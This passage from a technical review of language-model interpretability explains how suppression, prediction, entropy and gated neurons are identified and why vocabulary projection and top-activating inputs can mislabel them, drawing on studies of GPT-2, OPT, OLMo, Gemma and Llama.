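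Kurtosis and skew can be much larger in magnitude in a real vocabulary. A neuron that lowered 1 percent of all tokens by the same amount and left the rest unchanged would have a kurtosis of about 98 and a skew of about −9.8.

Reversing a neuron's output direction changes the sign of its skew but leaves its kurtosis and variance the same. A search for high kurtosis therefore finds neurons with a clear effect on particular words, but doesn't show whether they raise or lower those words. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, offer some evidence that high kurtosis picks out neurons with a single clear meaning. They took neurons in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B that other researchers had tied to single concepts, and compared them with random neurons from the same layers. The median concept neuron had higher kurtosis than 90 percent of the random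 neurons in the Llama model and 95 percent in OLMo.

Low kurtosis is harder to interpret. The same study treats low-kurtosis neurons as possible mixtures of several high-kurtosis directions, and its method splits a neuron's weights into these directions, each with its own set of words. The test for suppression neurons could easily miss a neuron that lowers years and raises several unrelated groups of words. The test also misses the mixed neuron in the last row of the table, which suppresses one word as strongly as it promotes another and has zero skew.

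### Years and open parentheses

One neuron in GPT-2 Medium lowers whole-number tokens between 1700 and 2050, which are nearly always years in ordinary text. Another raises the same tokens, and a third lowers tokens that contain an open parenthesis. Each of these neurons is easy to describe when all its effects are laid out by type of token.

A suppression neuron's inputs can make it look as though it promotes the tokens it makes less likely. Gurnee and colleagues found that these neurons are active far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. For example, a neuron that makes years less likely is typically active just before a year such as "1970". The researchers' explanation is that the neuron becomes active when a year is plausible but not certain.

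Years can be common where this neuron is active even though the neuron makes the model less likely to predict them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year comes next in 40 percent of the places where the neuron is active and in 1 percent of other places. Where the neuron is active, the model gives years a total probability of 40 percent, but would give them 60 percent without the neuron. Counting next words would show that years are 40 times as common where the neuron is active, even though it lowers their probability by 20 percentage points. This happens because contexts in which a year fits both activate the neuron and lead writers to use years. The text was written before the model read it, so the neuron cannot change how often years appear in it.

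If an explainer model were given this neuron's top-activating inputs, it would get phrases like "was born in 1970" and "has run since 1985", with "in" and "since" marked. It would probably label the neuron "years" or "words that come before a year", and that label would probably score well at detection. This is a prediction from the neuron's activations, since Gurnee and colleagues did not put the neuron through a labelling pipeline, but another kind of label seems unlikely.

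Looking at the token after the activation peak helped Lin improve the label "citation numbers" to "say 8", but it would make this neuron's label worse. That token would often be a year, so the new label would be "say a year", the opposite of the neuron's effect. Neuronpedia's newer labels would not help much either, because the ten promoted tokens added to the explainer model's prompt are likely to be unrelated words with small positive effects. Giving the explainer model the sign of the skew would be more useful.

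### Where suppression neurons lie

Gurnee and colleagues computed the same statistics for every neuron in all five copies of GPT-2 Medium, including those without counterparts. Prediction neurons become increasingly common from about the middle of the 24 layers onwards, until a sudden shift at the very end to a much larger number of suppression neurons. This pattern hardly varies among the five copies.

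GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, and the researchers worried that this might produce the pattern. They repeated the analysis on five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, which have separate matrices, and the results were largely the same. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, applied the same automatic classification to a wider range of models, including Microsoft's Phi family. Suppression neurons outnumbered prediction neurons in the last few layers.

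The evidence about whether the neuron promotes or suppresses a word is stronger here than for the OPT neurons that suppress "weather" and "school", because few or no layers come after this neuron to change what it adds.

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) extended the finding to looped models, which run some of their layers several times before they predict a token. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, they measured the fraction of prediction and suppression neurons in each layer of several ordinary and looped models. The looped models tended to follow the same progression through their layers as the ordinary ones. Most of the looped models they studied end with a coda, a few layers that run only once, and the prediction and suppression neurons tend to be there.

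Ouro, a looped model with 1.4 billion parameters, has no coda and runs all 24 of its layers four times, so its prediction and suppression neurons sit inside the repeated block. Each pass therefore ends with layers that push the residual stream towards particular next words, and the next pass starts from the result. Blayney and colleagues found that the early layers of later passes partly undo that push. When they used vocabulary projection to read off an answer after every layer, accuracy within a later pass first fell and then rose.

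They replicated the finding about where these neurons lie, using only the weights. A neuron's weights are the same on every pass, so the count cannot show which passes it is active on. They also did not repeat the comparison that shows why these neurons are so easy to mislabel, which is between a neuron's activations and the next token.

### Why a model might lower a likely word

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that prediction and suppression neurons work as an ensemble. Many neurons of both kinds act on the same set of tokens. If these neurons make partly independent errors in predicting whether a year comes next, their combined output can be more reliable than that of any one neuron. The suppression neurons would then correct overconfident predictions from earlier layers. On this view, they help calibrate the model, so that when it gives years a probability of 40 percent, a year follows about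 40 percent of the time.

The invented numbers above show how this could reduce the loss in training. Without the neuron, the model would give years a probability of 60 percent where they follow only 40 percent of the time. To bring that estimate down to 40 percent, the neuron has to subtract 0.81 from the logit of every year. If the loss counts only whether the next word is a year, the neuron raises it from 0.51 to 0.92 when a year follows and lowers it from 0.92 to 0.51 when one doesn't. The second case is more common, so the average loss falls from 0.75 to 0.67, even though the neuron makes the right answer less likely in 40 percent of cases.

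The hypothesis fits three observations about suppression neurons. They are active where the words they suppress are plausible, they act on the same words as prediction neurons, and they come after most prediction neurons, when there is already a prediction to correct. The researchers also found few neurons with nearly identical weights, as expected if neurons that respond to the same thing are separate estimates rather than copies. They note that this finding could be explained equally well by the neurons responding to the same common inputs but different rare ones.

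None of this directly tests calibration. One could test it by removing the neurons that suppress years and checking whether the model then gives years too much probability. Gurnee and colleagues did not report such an experiment for suppression neurons, although they intervened on entropy neurons, which change the model's overall confidence without favouring any set of words.

Lad and colleagues come somewhat closer, with an experiment on whole layers. They ran each of five consecutive layers twice. When the layers came from the second half of the model, the predictions became more concentrated on a few words, and repeating layers at around 80 to 90 percent of the depth also improved benchmark results. They link this to a general sharpening of the prediction in the last layers, where suppression neurons become common. But repeating a layer also repeats its attention heads and prediction neurons,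 so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of suppression. Sharper predictions are also not necessarily better calibrated. Lowering years spreads the probability out if they lead by a wide margin, while lowering a set of words in second place concentrates it. Lad and colleagues suggest that suppression neurons lower improbable words, among other things, which seems hard to reconcile with the finding that the neurons are most active when their words are likely.

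Lowering the right answer's probability can also be a fault. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found that on character-counting tasks, the right count could be recovered from the models' activations, but the last layers made it less likely. Nearly all of this effect came from the final layer's neurons, which suppressed about 7.5 percent of the right answer's probability, compared with about 0.2 percent for that layer's attention heads. The paper concludes that late layers override a correct answer in favour of simpler rules of thumb. This doesn't refute Gurnee and colleagues, because a mechanism that improves calibration over all text could still hurt performance on one narrow task, as L10H7 does on the indirect-object task. The measurement covers the final layer's neurons as a group, so how much of the effect comes from suppression neurons, as Gurnee and colleagues define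 them, is unknown.

### Neurons that erase the word just read

The OPT neurons that Voita and colleagues describe, by contrast, lower the probability of the word the model has just read. In "The weather in 1970 was fine", such a neuron would be active at "weather" and lower the probability of "weather". A neuron that suppresses years would more likely be active at "in" and lower the probability of the next word, "1970".

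Voita and colleagues recorded the activations of neurons in OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters, on more than 5 million tokens of text. An OPT neuron's activation is exactly zero when the neuron is inactive, so they did not need to choose a threshold. They looked in the first half of each model for neurons that detect particular tokens, in three steps:

1. They kept neurons for which one to five tokens accounted for at least 95 percent of activations.
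2. Among those tokens, they kept the ones that activated the neuron at least 95 percent of the times they appeared.
3. They kept the neuron only if the remaining tokens still accounted for at least 95 percent of its activations.

The 66-billion-parameter model has 5,351 neurons that pass. Most respond to variants of a single word, such as "title", "Title" and "titles". These neurons cover at most about 1,500 tokens in any one layer, but the layers cover mostly different tokens, and together they cover more than 10,000.

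The second step separates these neurons from the suppression neurons in GPT-2. A neuron that is active on at least 95 percent of occurrences of "weather" can depend only slightly on the rest of the text, so its activation cannot track the model's estimate of what comes next.

Voita and colleagues projected the neurons' output directions onto the vocabulary to see which tokens each neuron raises and lowers most. The "title" neuron, in one of the first layers, raises "holder" by 0.08 per unit of activation and lowers " title" by 0.09. One of the two examples from layer 10 activates on "he", "him", "himself" and their capitalized forms. The four tokens it lowers most are all forms of "his", which is not among the tokens that activate it. This neuron may be removing broader information than the identity of one token, perhaps that the word was a masculine pronoun.

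Over 80 percent of these neurons lower the scores of the tokens that trigger them. This is less striking than it sounds, because a random direction would lower a given token's score about half the time. The examples are more persuasive, because the triggering word would be very unlikely to land at the very bottom of a list of some 50,000 tokens by chance, although Voita and colleagues note that it isn't always at the bottom.

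Vocabulary projection is usually least reliable in early layers, but there is a reason to trust it more for the claim about erasing. OPT, like GPT-2, uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so the vector that represents "weather" as a possible next word is also the vector added to the residual stream when "weather" is the input token. A neuron that writes in the opposite direction removes part of what the embedding added, whatever later layers do. Avrahamy and colleagues use similar reasoning to justify projecting weights from an early layer of Gemma-2, which also uses one matrix for both. We can't conclude from this that the neuron makes "weather" less likely as the next word, because dozens of layers still have to act on the stream.

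Evidence from GPT-2 on whether early neurons remove information is mixed. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that respond to single words, mainly in the first two layers, and interpreted them as adding to the information in a token's embedding. But they also report that almost all neurons active on a very large share of tokens have output directions nearly opposite to their input directions, so they reduce whatever they respond to. These neurons lie mostly in the first quarter of the model, and Gurnee and colleagues list them among the results they don't fully understand. These frequently active neurons can't be word detectors like those in OPT, which are active on only a handful of tokens.

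Whole layers can also remove information. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that neighbouring layers systematically counteract each other's contributions to the residual stream in five of seven major open models. This makes it more plausible that a model has neurons that remove information. It also means that a vector that a neuron adds in an early layer may not last long enough to affect the output as its vocabulary projection suggests.

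Unlike these neurons, the single-word SAE features that Cho and colleagues ablated mostly promote their own word. The difference probably comes from what each unit represents. A feature for "weather" helps reconstruct the residual stream, so it adds "weather" when the stream contains it, whereas a neuron's output is a change to the stream, which can either add or remove "weather".

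## Neurons whose promoted-word list gives the wrong sign or no answer

Vocabulary projection gives the right sign for the GPT-2 neurons that suppress years, but it gives the wrong sign when a neuron's activation is negative, which can happen in most current models. The neuron then lowers the scores of the words at the top of its list and raises those at the bottom. Other neurons have uninformative lists because they change how confident the model is and hardly affect which words it favours.

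### Negative activations

A neuron in GPT-2 or OPT has one input direction, and its activation is never far below zero. Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo use gated neurons, which have two input directions, w_gate and w_in. If x is the normalized residual stream, a gated neuron adds this vector to the stream:

Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x) × w_out

Swish(g) is g/(1 + e^−g) (Gemma uses a similar function). It is close to g when g is large and positive and close to zero when g is large and negative, with a shallow dip in between that goes no lower than about −0.28. The gate value g therefore mostly determines how strongly the neuron acts. The linear value, w_in · x, can have either sign, and so can the activation, which is Swish(g) times the linear value.

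Suppose w_out adds 2 to the logit of "rain" for each unit of activation, so vocabulary projection lists "rain" as a promoted word. If the gate value is 1 and the linear value is −1.5, the activation is −1.5 and the neuron adds 2 × (−1.5) = −3 to the logit. This divides the odds of "rain", relative to any word whose logit the neuron doesn't change, by about 20. A linear value of +1.5 would multiply the odds by about 20.

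The output direction alone can't show whether a gated neuron more often promotes or suppresses the words on its list. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out that reversing the signs of both w_in and w_out leaves a neuron's behaviour unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel, but reverses its vocabulary list. Two gated neurons can therefore behave identically on every text and have opposite lists. Their top-activating inputs also differ, because one neuron's most negative activations are the other's most positive ones.

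### Guessing the sign from the weights

Gerstner and Schütze wanted to sort the neurons of OLMo-7B into prediction and suppression neurons. For GPT-2, the sign of the skew was enough. For gated neurons like OLMo-7B's, they multiplied the skew by the cosine similarity between w_in and w_gate, and called the neuron a prediction neuron if the product was positive. A gated neuron is strongly active only when x points along w_gate, so the linear value will probably be positive if w_in points roughly the same way as w_gate and negative if it points the opposite way.

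Gerstner and Schütze call the rule not very trustworthy, and their own case studies support this. They examined six neurons and recorded each one's strongest positive and negative activations on 20 million tokens of text. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the rule to their published weights. The skew is inferred from whether the main word is at the top or the bottom of the list.

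| Main word | Place in the list | Strongest activations | Effect on the word at the strongest | Similarity of w_in and w_gate | Rule's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "review" | Top | +13.75, −2.25 | Raises | 0.53 | Prediction |
| "well" | Top | +18.63, −3.66 | Raises | 0.48 | Prediction |
| "these" | Top | +12.79, −2.18 | Raises | 0.50 | Prediction |
| "when" | Bottom | +2.67, −6.14 | Raises | −0.45 | Prediction |
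| "there" | Top | +14.41, −2.31 | Raises | −0.03 | Suppression |
| "again" | Bottom | +5.12, −3.48 | Lowers | −0.72 | Prediction |

The "when" neuron promotes "when" in contexts that call for a word about time. Vocabulary projection alone would misclassify it as a suppression neuron because its strongest activations are negative, so a correction is necessary.

The rule fails on the "there" neuron, which Gerstner and Schütze had picked as the clearest suppression neuron. Its two input directions have a cosine similarity of −0.03, which is too close to zero to be much use for prediction, and most gated neurons have similarities near zero. Two input directions can still respond to the same concept when their similarity is near zero. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, yet each has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with (1, 1). If (1, 1) stood for "here", a residual stream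 containing "here" would give positive values for both. Both input directions of the "there" neuron respond to words like "here", so its activation is positive in a phrase such as "here or", and it promotes "there". Gerstner and Schütze call this arrangement double checking, and think it lets a neuron respond to a concept more precisely.

The "again" neuron can either lower or raise the logit of "again". Its strongest activations are often on punctuation before "meanwhile" or "instead", where it lowers that logit. On words such as "once", after which "again" is plausible, the gate value falls in the activation function's shallow dip below zero, so the neuron's activation is weakly negative and it raises the logit.

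The safer method is to run the model on text and record the sign of each neuron's activations. For OLMo-7B, finding the texts that produce each neuron's most positive and most negative activations took about 25 hours on one graphics processor, while comparing the weights takes less than a minute per model.

### Neurons that strengthen or remove what they detect

The similarity between w_in and w_out shows whether a neuron tends to strengthen or weaken the direction it detects. It is a more dependable guide than the word list because it doesn't change when both vectors are reversed. Gerstner and Schütze used it, together with the similarity between w_gate and w_out, to sort every neuron in 12 models into six classes. They counted two directions as aligned if their cosine similarity was above 0.5 and opposed if it was below −0.5.

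| Class | How the output direction relates to the input directions | Neurons in OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Aligned with w_in, and aligned with or opposed to w_gate | 260 (0.1%) |
| Conditional enrichment | Aligned with w_in only | 122,347 (34.7%) |
| Depletion | Opposed to w_in, and aligned with or opposed to w_gate | 847 (0.2%) |
| Conditional depletion | Opposed to w_in only | 12,483 (3.5%) |
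| Proportional change | Aligned with or opposed to w_gate only | 23,942 (6.8%) |
| Orthogonal output | Neither | 192,377 (54.6%) |

Suppose w_in and w_out both represent "review", and w_gate detects that a verb should come next. When the gate is open, this conditional enrichment neuron raises "review" if the stream already points toward it and lowers it further if the stream points away. Neither "promotes *review*" nor "suppresses *review*" would be a correct label, because the neuron strengthens whichever tendency is already there. A conditional depletion neuron weakens the existing tendency instead.

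Llama-3.2-3B follows the usual pattern across layers. A quarter of its neurons, and half of those in layers 7 to 11, fall outside the orthogonal class. More than 80 percent of these are conditional enrichment neurons. Depletion neurons are rare and appear mostly in the last few layers. Some models depart from this pattern in particular layers. In Yi-6B, 68 percent of the neurons in the first layer are conditional enrichment neurons, but almost none in the layers just after it are. In OLMo-1B, conditional depletion neurons peak in layer 9 of 16, where they make up 1,418 of the 8,192 neurons.

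In all 12 gated models, the median similarity between a neuron's input weights (w_in) and output weights (w_out) is positive in the early and middle layers and negative in the final layers. In GPT-2 and OPT, the neurons that remove what they respond to are mostly in early layers, so results about those neurons may not apply to gated models. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that enrichment neurons add related information, such as "Dublin" when the stream contains "Ireland", and that depletion neurons later remove what the prediction no longer needs. They had not tested this by ablation.

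### Splitting a neuron into several word lists

A single list also works badly for a neuron that does several things. ROTATE, the method of Avrahamy and colleagues, splits such a neuron's weights into separate directions, which they call vocabulary channels. It uses only the weights and works as follows:

1. Start with a weight vector w and reflect it with a matrix R = I − 2hhᵀ/‖h‖², where h is a random vector. This gives a new vector v of the same length.
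2. Project v onto the vocabulary and compute the kurtosis of its effects on the words.
3. Adjust h by gradient descent to raise the kurtosis while keeping v close to w. The quantity to minimize is −λ log(1 + kurtosis) + 1 − cos(w, v), where λ sets the balance between the two aims.
4. Save v as a channel, exclude the words that stand out in it, and start again from w. The exclusion stops the method from finding the same channel again.

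Fifty rounds recover most of the original vector. Splitting all the neurons in one layer of Gemma-2-2B takes about 3.8 hours on one processor.

Gemma neuron 9005 in layer 18 promotes different words depending on the sign of its activation. In code and formal text about negation, its activation is positive, up to about 2.8, and it promotes "negative" and "positive". In phrases like "it wasn't until 1817", its activation reaches −4.5, and it promotes "wasn't", "until" and "wait". These last three words are at the bottom of their channels' lists, so a negative activation promotes them. A label based only on the highest activations would miss the neuron's negative role, which is the stronger of the two.

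Avrahamy and colleagues tested the method on 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. To test the input side, they had a language model describe each channel and then write sentences that did and didn't fit the description. The fitting sentences activated the neuron significantly more than the others for 46 to 71 percent of channels, compared with 33 to 49 percent for descriptions based on SAE features and 17 to 25 percent for random ones. In a smaller test on Gemma, cutting the neuron's ordinary word list into slices of 50 reached only 10 percent.

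To test the output side, they inserted a neuron's output direction in place of a word in a prompt that makes the model repeat words, then counted the words it wrote. Removing a channel from the direction cut that channel's words by 87 to 90 percent, while removing a different channel increased them by 14 to 24 percent on average. This is good evidence that the channels are separable parts of the weights, but weaker evidence about ordinary text, where the neuron adds its whole output direction at once and the channels can partly cancel.

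That caveat matters because ordinary projection can miss most of the channels' top words. For 20 neurons' gate directions, 97 percent of these words were outside the top 200 in the undivided direction's list, and their median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000. If the same holds for output directions, the neuron as a whole has almost no direct effect on many of the channels' words.

A judge model also preferred neuron descriptions based on the channels to those written from top-activating inputs in 63 to 69 percent of comparisons on moderately activating texts. On the most strongly activating texts, the channel-based descriptions only about tied with descriptions that combined top-activating inputs and vocabulary projection. The method produces separate descriptions for positive and negative activations, which addresses part of the sign problem. But the judge chose the description that better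 explained why the neuron was active, so these comparisons don't test whether the descriptions correctly state the neuron's effect on the output.

### Neurons that change the model's confidence

Avrahamy and colleagues note that their method can't describe neurons that work outside the vocabulary. The best-known examples are entropy neurons (entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is). Gurnee and colleagues found one, L23.945, in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium. It had the 15th-largest weights in the model, yet its direct effects on the logits varied less from word to word than any other neuron's. This was puzzling because training penalizes large weights, so a neuron that keeps them ought to be useful.

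L23.945 affects the output through the final LayerNorm, which the model applies just before the unembedding. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the residual-stream vector's entries and divides the result by their standard deviation. L23.945 adds a long vector in a direction that has almost no direct effect on the logits. This increases the standard deviation, so LayerNorm shrinks everything else in the stream, which shrinks all the logits.

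Suppose the rest of the residual stream has length 1 after the mean is subtracted, and an entropy neuron adds a vector of length 1.73 at right angles to it. The total length is then √(1 + 3) = 2, so LayerNorm divides by twice as much and the logits halve.

| | First word | Second word | Third word | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits before | 4 | 2 | 0 | |
| Probabilities before | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 0.44 |
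| Logits after | 2 | 1 | 0 | |
| Probabilities after | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 0.83 |

The ranking stays the same, but the model is less confident. The loss rises from 0.14 to 0.41 if the first word is right, and falls from 4.14 to 2.41 if the third is right. Vocabulary projection would show none of this, since it would list whichever words had the largest of many tiny effects. The neuron in the coffee example that changed no logits was neutral only because the normalization was held fixed.

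To test the idea, Gurnee and colleagues set L23.945 to a range of fixed activations and compared it with 20 random neurons from the last two layers. Higher activations greatly increased the number LayerNorm divides by and raised the entropy, but hardly changed the rank of the correct next word. Neuron L22.2882, one layer earlier, writes in nearly the opposite direction (cosine similarity −0.886). Raising its activation had the reverse effect, making the model more confident. Gurnee and colleagues warned that fixed activations don't show how the model uses these neurons on ordinary text. In some cases, raising L23.945's activation lowered the entropy.

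### Testing the role of LayerNorm

In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) split GPT-2 Small's unembedding into 768 directions, ordered by how strongly each affects the logits. They found that entropy neurons write almost entirely to the last dozen or so, which have almost no effect on the logits.

They then replaced each neuron's activation with its average, once letting LayerNorm's divisor change in response and once holding it fixed. Fixing the divisor made no significant difference to the change in loss for 100 random neurons, but it made the change much smaller for six entropy neurons. LayerNorm accounted for about 80 percent of the effect of such neurons in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40 percent in Pythia and Gemma 2B.

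Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* by removing LayerNorm from GPT-2. They replaced its changing divisor with a constant, one LayerNorm at a time, and retrained the model briefly after each step. In the original GPT-2 Medium, ablating any of the three strongest entropy neurons increased the loss. In the version without LayerNorm, ablating them had no effect. The ablations also had a much smaller effect in a control model that got the same amount of retraining but kept LayerNorm, so retraining explains only part of the drop in their effect. The model without LayerNorm was overconfident, with an average entropy of 2.53 instead of 2.86. Baroni and colleagues think that losing the entropy neurons is only part of the reason.

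They also measured how much holding the normalization fixed distorts estimates for other units. For attention heads in GPT-2 Small, the estimated direct effect on the correct word's logit was off by an average of 49 percent of the typical effect. Without LayerNorm, the error was zero. The size of a direct effect read from the weights can therefore be far off, even for units that aren't entropy neurons. This doesn't mean that the heads' word lists are wrong by half, because the error comes entirely from rescaling what the rest of the stream contributes.

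### When entropy neurons are active

On ordinary text, the strongest entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small, 11.2378, seems to reduce the model's confidence in its predictions. When Stolfo and colleagues capped the neuron's activation at its average value, the loss fell slightly on words the model predicted correctly and rose much more on words where it was confidently wrong. In one text, the model confidently but wrongly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron's activity reduced the resulting loss.

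The hedging is strongest in repeated text. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small 100-token passages, each repeated. During the repeat, the model's predictions become very confident because it can copy. Limiting neuron 11.2378 to its average activation from the first occurrence reduced the entropy by up to 70 percent. The neuron's activity depended on the induction heads that do the copying. When the researchers made three of these heads attend only to the first token, the neuron's activation fell almost to its pre-repeat level.

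L10H7, the copy-suppressing head, also counteracts copying, but it lowers the copied word's score in particular, whereas an entropy neuron lowers confidence in whichever word the model ranks first. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) tested whether entropy neurons affect the model's choice between copying and remembering. They used prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of", which a model can complete with the copied "Italy" or the remembered "France". In Phi-1.5, they replaced the activations of 12 entropy neurons with averages. Of the answers that had been neither copied nor remembered, 2.5 percent became copies, compared with 0.3 percent when they ablated random neurons. Only 0.4 percent of the remembered answers became copies, compared with 0.2 percent for random neurons. The largest shifts towards copying in the other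 models were also small, at 6.2 percent in Llama-3-8B and 2 percent in Pythia-1.4B.

The model always gave its most probable answer in these tests, and rescaling all the logits can't change which answer is most probable. The switches to copying must therefore come from the neurons' small direct effects on particular words, so these neurons do more than adjust confidence. Tighidet and colleagues also found that entropy neurons in Llama-3-8B have smaller weights than other neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found L23.945 by searching for unusually large weights, a method that would miss the entropy neurons in Llama-3-8B.

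*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that chat models and the base models they are trained from have largely the same entropy neurons, with very similar weights. It concluded that these neurons can't explain why the two kinds of model differ in confidence. The comparison doesn't show whether the neurons are active more or less often after the extra training.

Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons that adjust confidence by directly raising or lowering each word's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the word's frequency. One of these, neuron 23.417 in Pythia 410M, lowers the logits of common words and raises those of rare ones. On average, this brings the model's predictions closer to the overall frequencies of words, although the neuron's word list suggests the opposite. This happens because the model otherwise predicts common words even more often than their frequency warrants.

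## Neuron groups in Llama that suppress a default word

Removing a neuron avoids the problem of signs. If a word becomes much more likely once the neuron is gone, the neuron was probably suppressing that word, whether its activation was positive or negative and whatever its word list suggests. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) removed thousands of small groups of neurons from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Many of the groups each suppressed one plausible word, and the model's predictions concentrated on that word when the group was removed.

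### Finding and testing the groups

The search used about 10 million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical web text. For each prompt, Shilov and colleagues estimated how much every neuron influenced the model's top prediction, ŷ, at the last position:

score = |h · ∂ log p(ŷ)/∂h|

Here h is the neuron's activation, and the derivative measures how quickly the log-probability of ŷ changes with h. A neuron with an activation of 2 and a derivative of −0.3 scores 0.6, which is roughly how much the log-probability would change if the neuron were set to zero. Because the score ignores the sign, neurons that make the top prediction less likely can score as highly as those that make it more likely.

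They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer and counted how often each pair of neurons appeared together. Neurons that score highly on many prompts will often appear together by chance, so they linked only pairs that did so far more often than their individual frequencies would predict. A clustering algorithm then divided the network into groups at six levels of granularity. They set aside 17 "always on" neurons, which were among the top scorers on more than a fifth of prompts, and kept groups of up to 128 neurons.

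The search left out the last two of the model's 32 layers, where influence is spread over more neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found that suppression neurons are most common at the very end of a model, so the search may have missed many of them.

Each group then had to pass three tests on new prompts. Each test sets neurons to zero at the last position and measures the KL divergence between the original and altered next-word predictions.

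| Test | Neurons set to zero | Required KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | The group | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All others in the same layers, except the always-on ones | At most 0.2 |
| Layer necessity | All in those layers, except the always-on ones | At least 0.7 |

The last test guards against a trivial pass. If a layer's neurons hardly matter for a prompt, keeping any handful of them will preserve the prediction. "Sufficient" has a narrow meaning here. The attention heads and all the other layers keep working, so a passing group accounts only for what the neurons in certain layers contribute to the prediction.

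After "an", one group of six neurons makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel. On prompts ending in "an", removing the six gave a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping only these six and four always-on neurons, out of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, gave a median of 0.053.

In 10.3 percent of held-out prompts, some group could account for at least one layer. For groups with shuffled members, the figure was about 3 percent, so passing this test once is weak evidence that a group is a real unit.

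### Labels written from what removal changes

Shilov and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, to classify the 5,281 groups from one level of granularity that passed the tests on at least ten prompts. For each group, it received up to 100 examples, each containing the last 200 characters of the prompt, the word that actually came next, and Llama's top three predictions with and without the group. The researchers told it to look at what changed between the two sets of predictions, "not at the topic of the text".

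Labelling pipelines that use only top-activating inputs cannot compare the model's predictions with and without a neuron group. Here, that comparison decides between labels that the texts alone could not separate. If the predictions without the group repeat one word across unrelated contexts, usually at a probability of 0.6 to 1, the group suppresses that word. If the predictions with the group share a word instead, the group promotes it. The instructions list "salt", "budget", "trust" and "bacteria" as examples of suppressed words.

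Removing a group of neurons can make a word more likely either because the group suppressed that word or because it promoted competing words. Comparing several contexts helps distinguish these explanations, because a neuron's output direction is fixed and so it directly raises the same words everywhere. If the intact model's predictions differ across contexts but removing the group always makes "salt" more likely, suppression of "salt" is the simpler explanation.

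About 1,030 groups (19.5 percent) belong to the class that Shilov and colleagues call token suppression. They cover 19.6 percent of the prompts that any classified group explains. The class is the second largest, after groups that complete common phrases (42.3 percent). Only 9 percent of groups promote the vocabulary of a topic, which is the role that a label written from inputs would most naturally suggest.

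The 19.5 percent figure overstates suppression because the class also includes groups that push one word everywhere, even where it is wrong. In an earlier manual review, such groups made up about 5 percent of all groups reviewed. If the same share holds here, about one group in seven suppresses a default word. The classifier's instructions also favored the suppression label when several labels fit, and Shilov and colleagues warn that the labels may be inaccurate or too broad.

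### Two neurons that hold down "fractions"

One group in this class consists of two neurons in layer 29. On a prompt ending in "we could conceivably give", the intact model's top prediction is "fractions", with a probability of 0.21. Without the two neurons, that probability rises to 0.74. The top prediction is the same in both cases, so comparing only the top words would miss the effect.

Removing the two neurons raises the odds of "fractions" from 0.21/0.79 (0.27) to 0.74/0.26 (2.85), a factor of about 10.7. The neurons therefore lower the logit of "fractions" by about ln 10.7 = 2.4 relative to the other words taken together. This is a total effect, which includes the response of the last two layers to the removal.

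Shilov and colleagues report that the group consistently lowers the probability of "fraction" across its prompts. An explainer model given only those prompts might well label the group "fractions", and it could make the same kind of mistake with the GPT-2 neuron that suppresses years.

### Why amplification can miss suppression

Removing a unit shows suppression well because it tests the unit in contexts where the suppressed word is likely. Amplifying the same unit on a neutral prompt may show nothing, since lowering the probability of an already unlikely word changes little. The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate this reasoning.

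Suppose a unit normally subtracts 3 from the logit of "salt". In a recipe, this lowers the probability of "salt" from 60 percent to 6.9 percent. After "I think", the probability of "salt" is 0.001 percent, and amplifying the unit there subtracts 10 from the logit. For comparison, the last row shows a unit that adds 10.

| Intervention | Probability of "salt" before | Probability after | KL divergence |
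|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the suppressing unit in a recipe | 6.9% | 60% | 0.64 |
| Amplify the suppressing unit after "I think" | 0.001% | 0.00000005% | 0.00009 |
| Amplify a promoting unit after "I think" | 0.001% | 18% | 0.20 |

Amplifying the suppressing unit divides the probability of "salt" by about 22,000, yet the model's text hardly changes. Even if the unit erased a word, the probabilities of all other words would grow only by a factor of 1/(1 − p), where p is the erased word's original probability. With p at 0.001 percent, that factor is 1.00001. If the model writes 25 words after "I think" and "salt" has this probability at each position, "salt" would appear in about one text in 4,000 without the intervention.

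Steering could still change the text for other reasons. Amplifying a unit strongly may raise unrelated words at the top of its list, or add a vector so long that the final normalization shrinks everything else. A reader would then describe those side effects and miss the suppression. It would be better to amplify the unit on a prompt where the suppressed word is likely, or to reverse the sign of the amplification, which would raise "salt" to 18 percent in the example.

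### What removal can miss

Removing a unit shows nothing on prompts where the unit is inactive, so someone first has to find prompts that activate it. Removal can also show nothing when other units do the same job.

The group that acts after "an" illustrates the second problem. Shilov and colleagues kept only its six neurons and the always-on ones in the relevant layers, then removed every possible subset of the six. With only the strongest of the six kept, the mean divergence was 0.68, compared with 4.56 when all six were removed. But removing only the strongest left the divergence at 0.06 to 0.07, about the same as with all six. Someone who tested one neuron at a time would conclude that none of them matters. In a group that copies names from earlier in the text, by contrast, removing one particular neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

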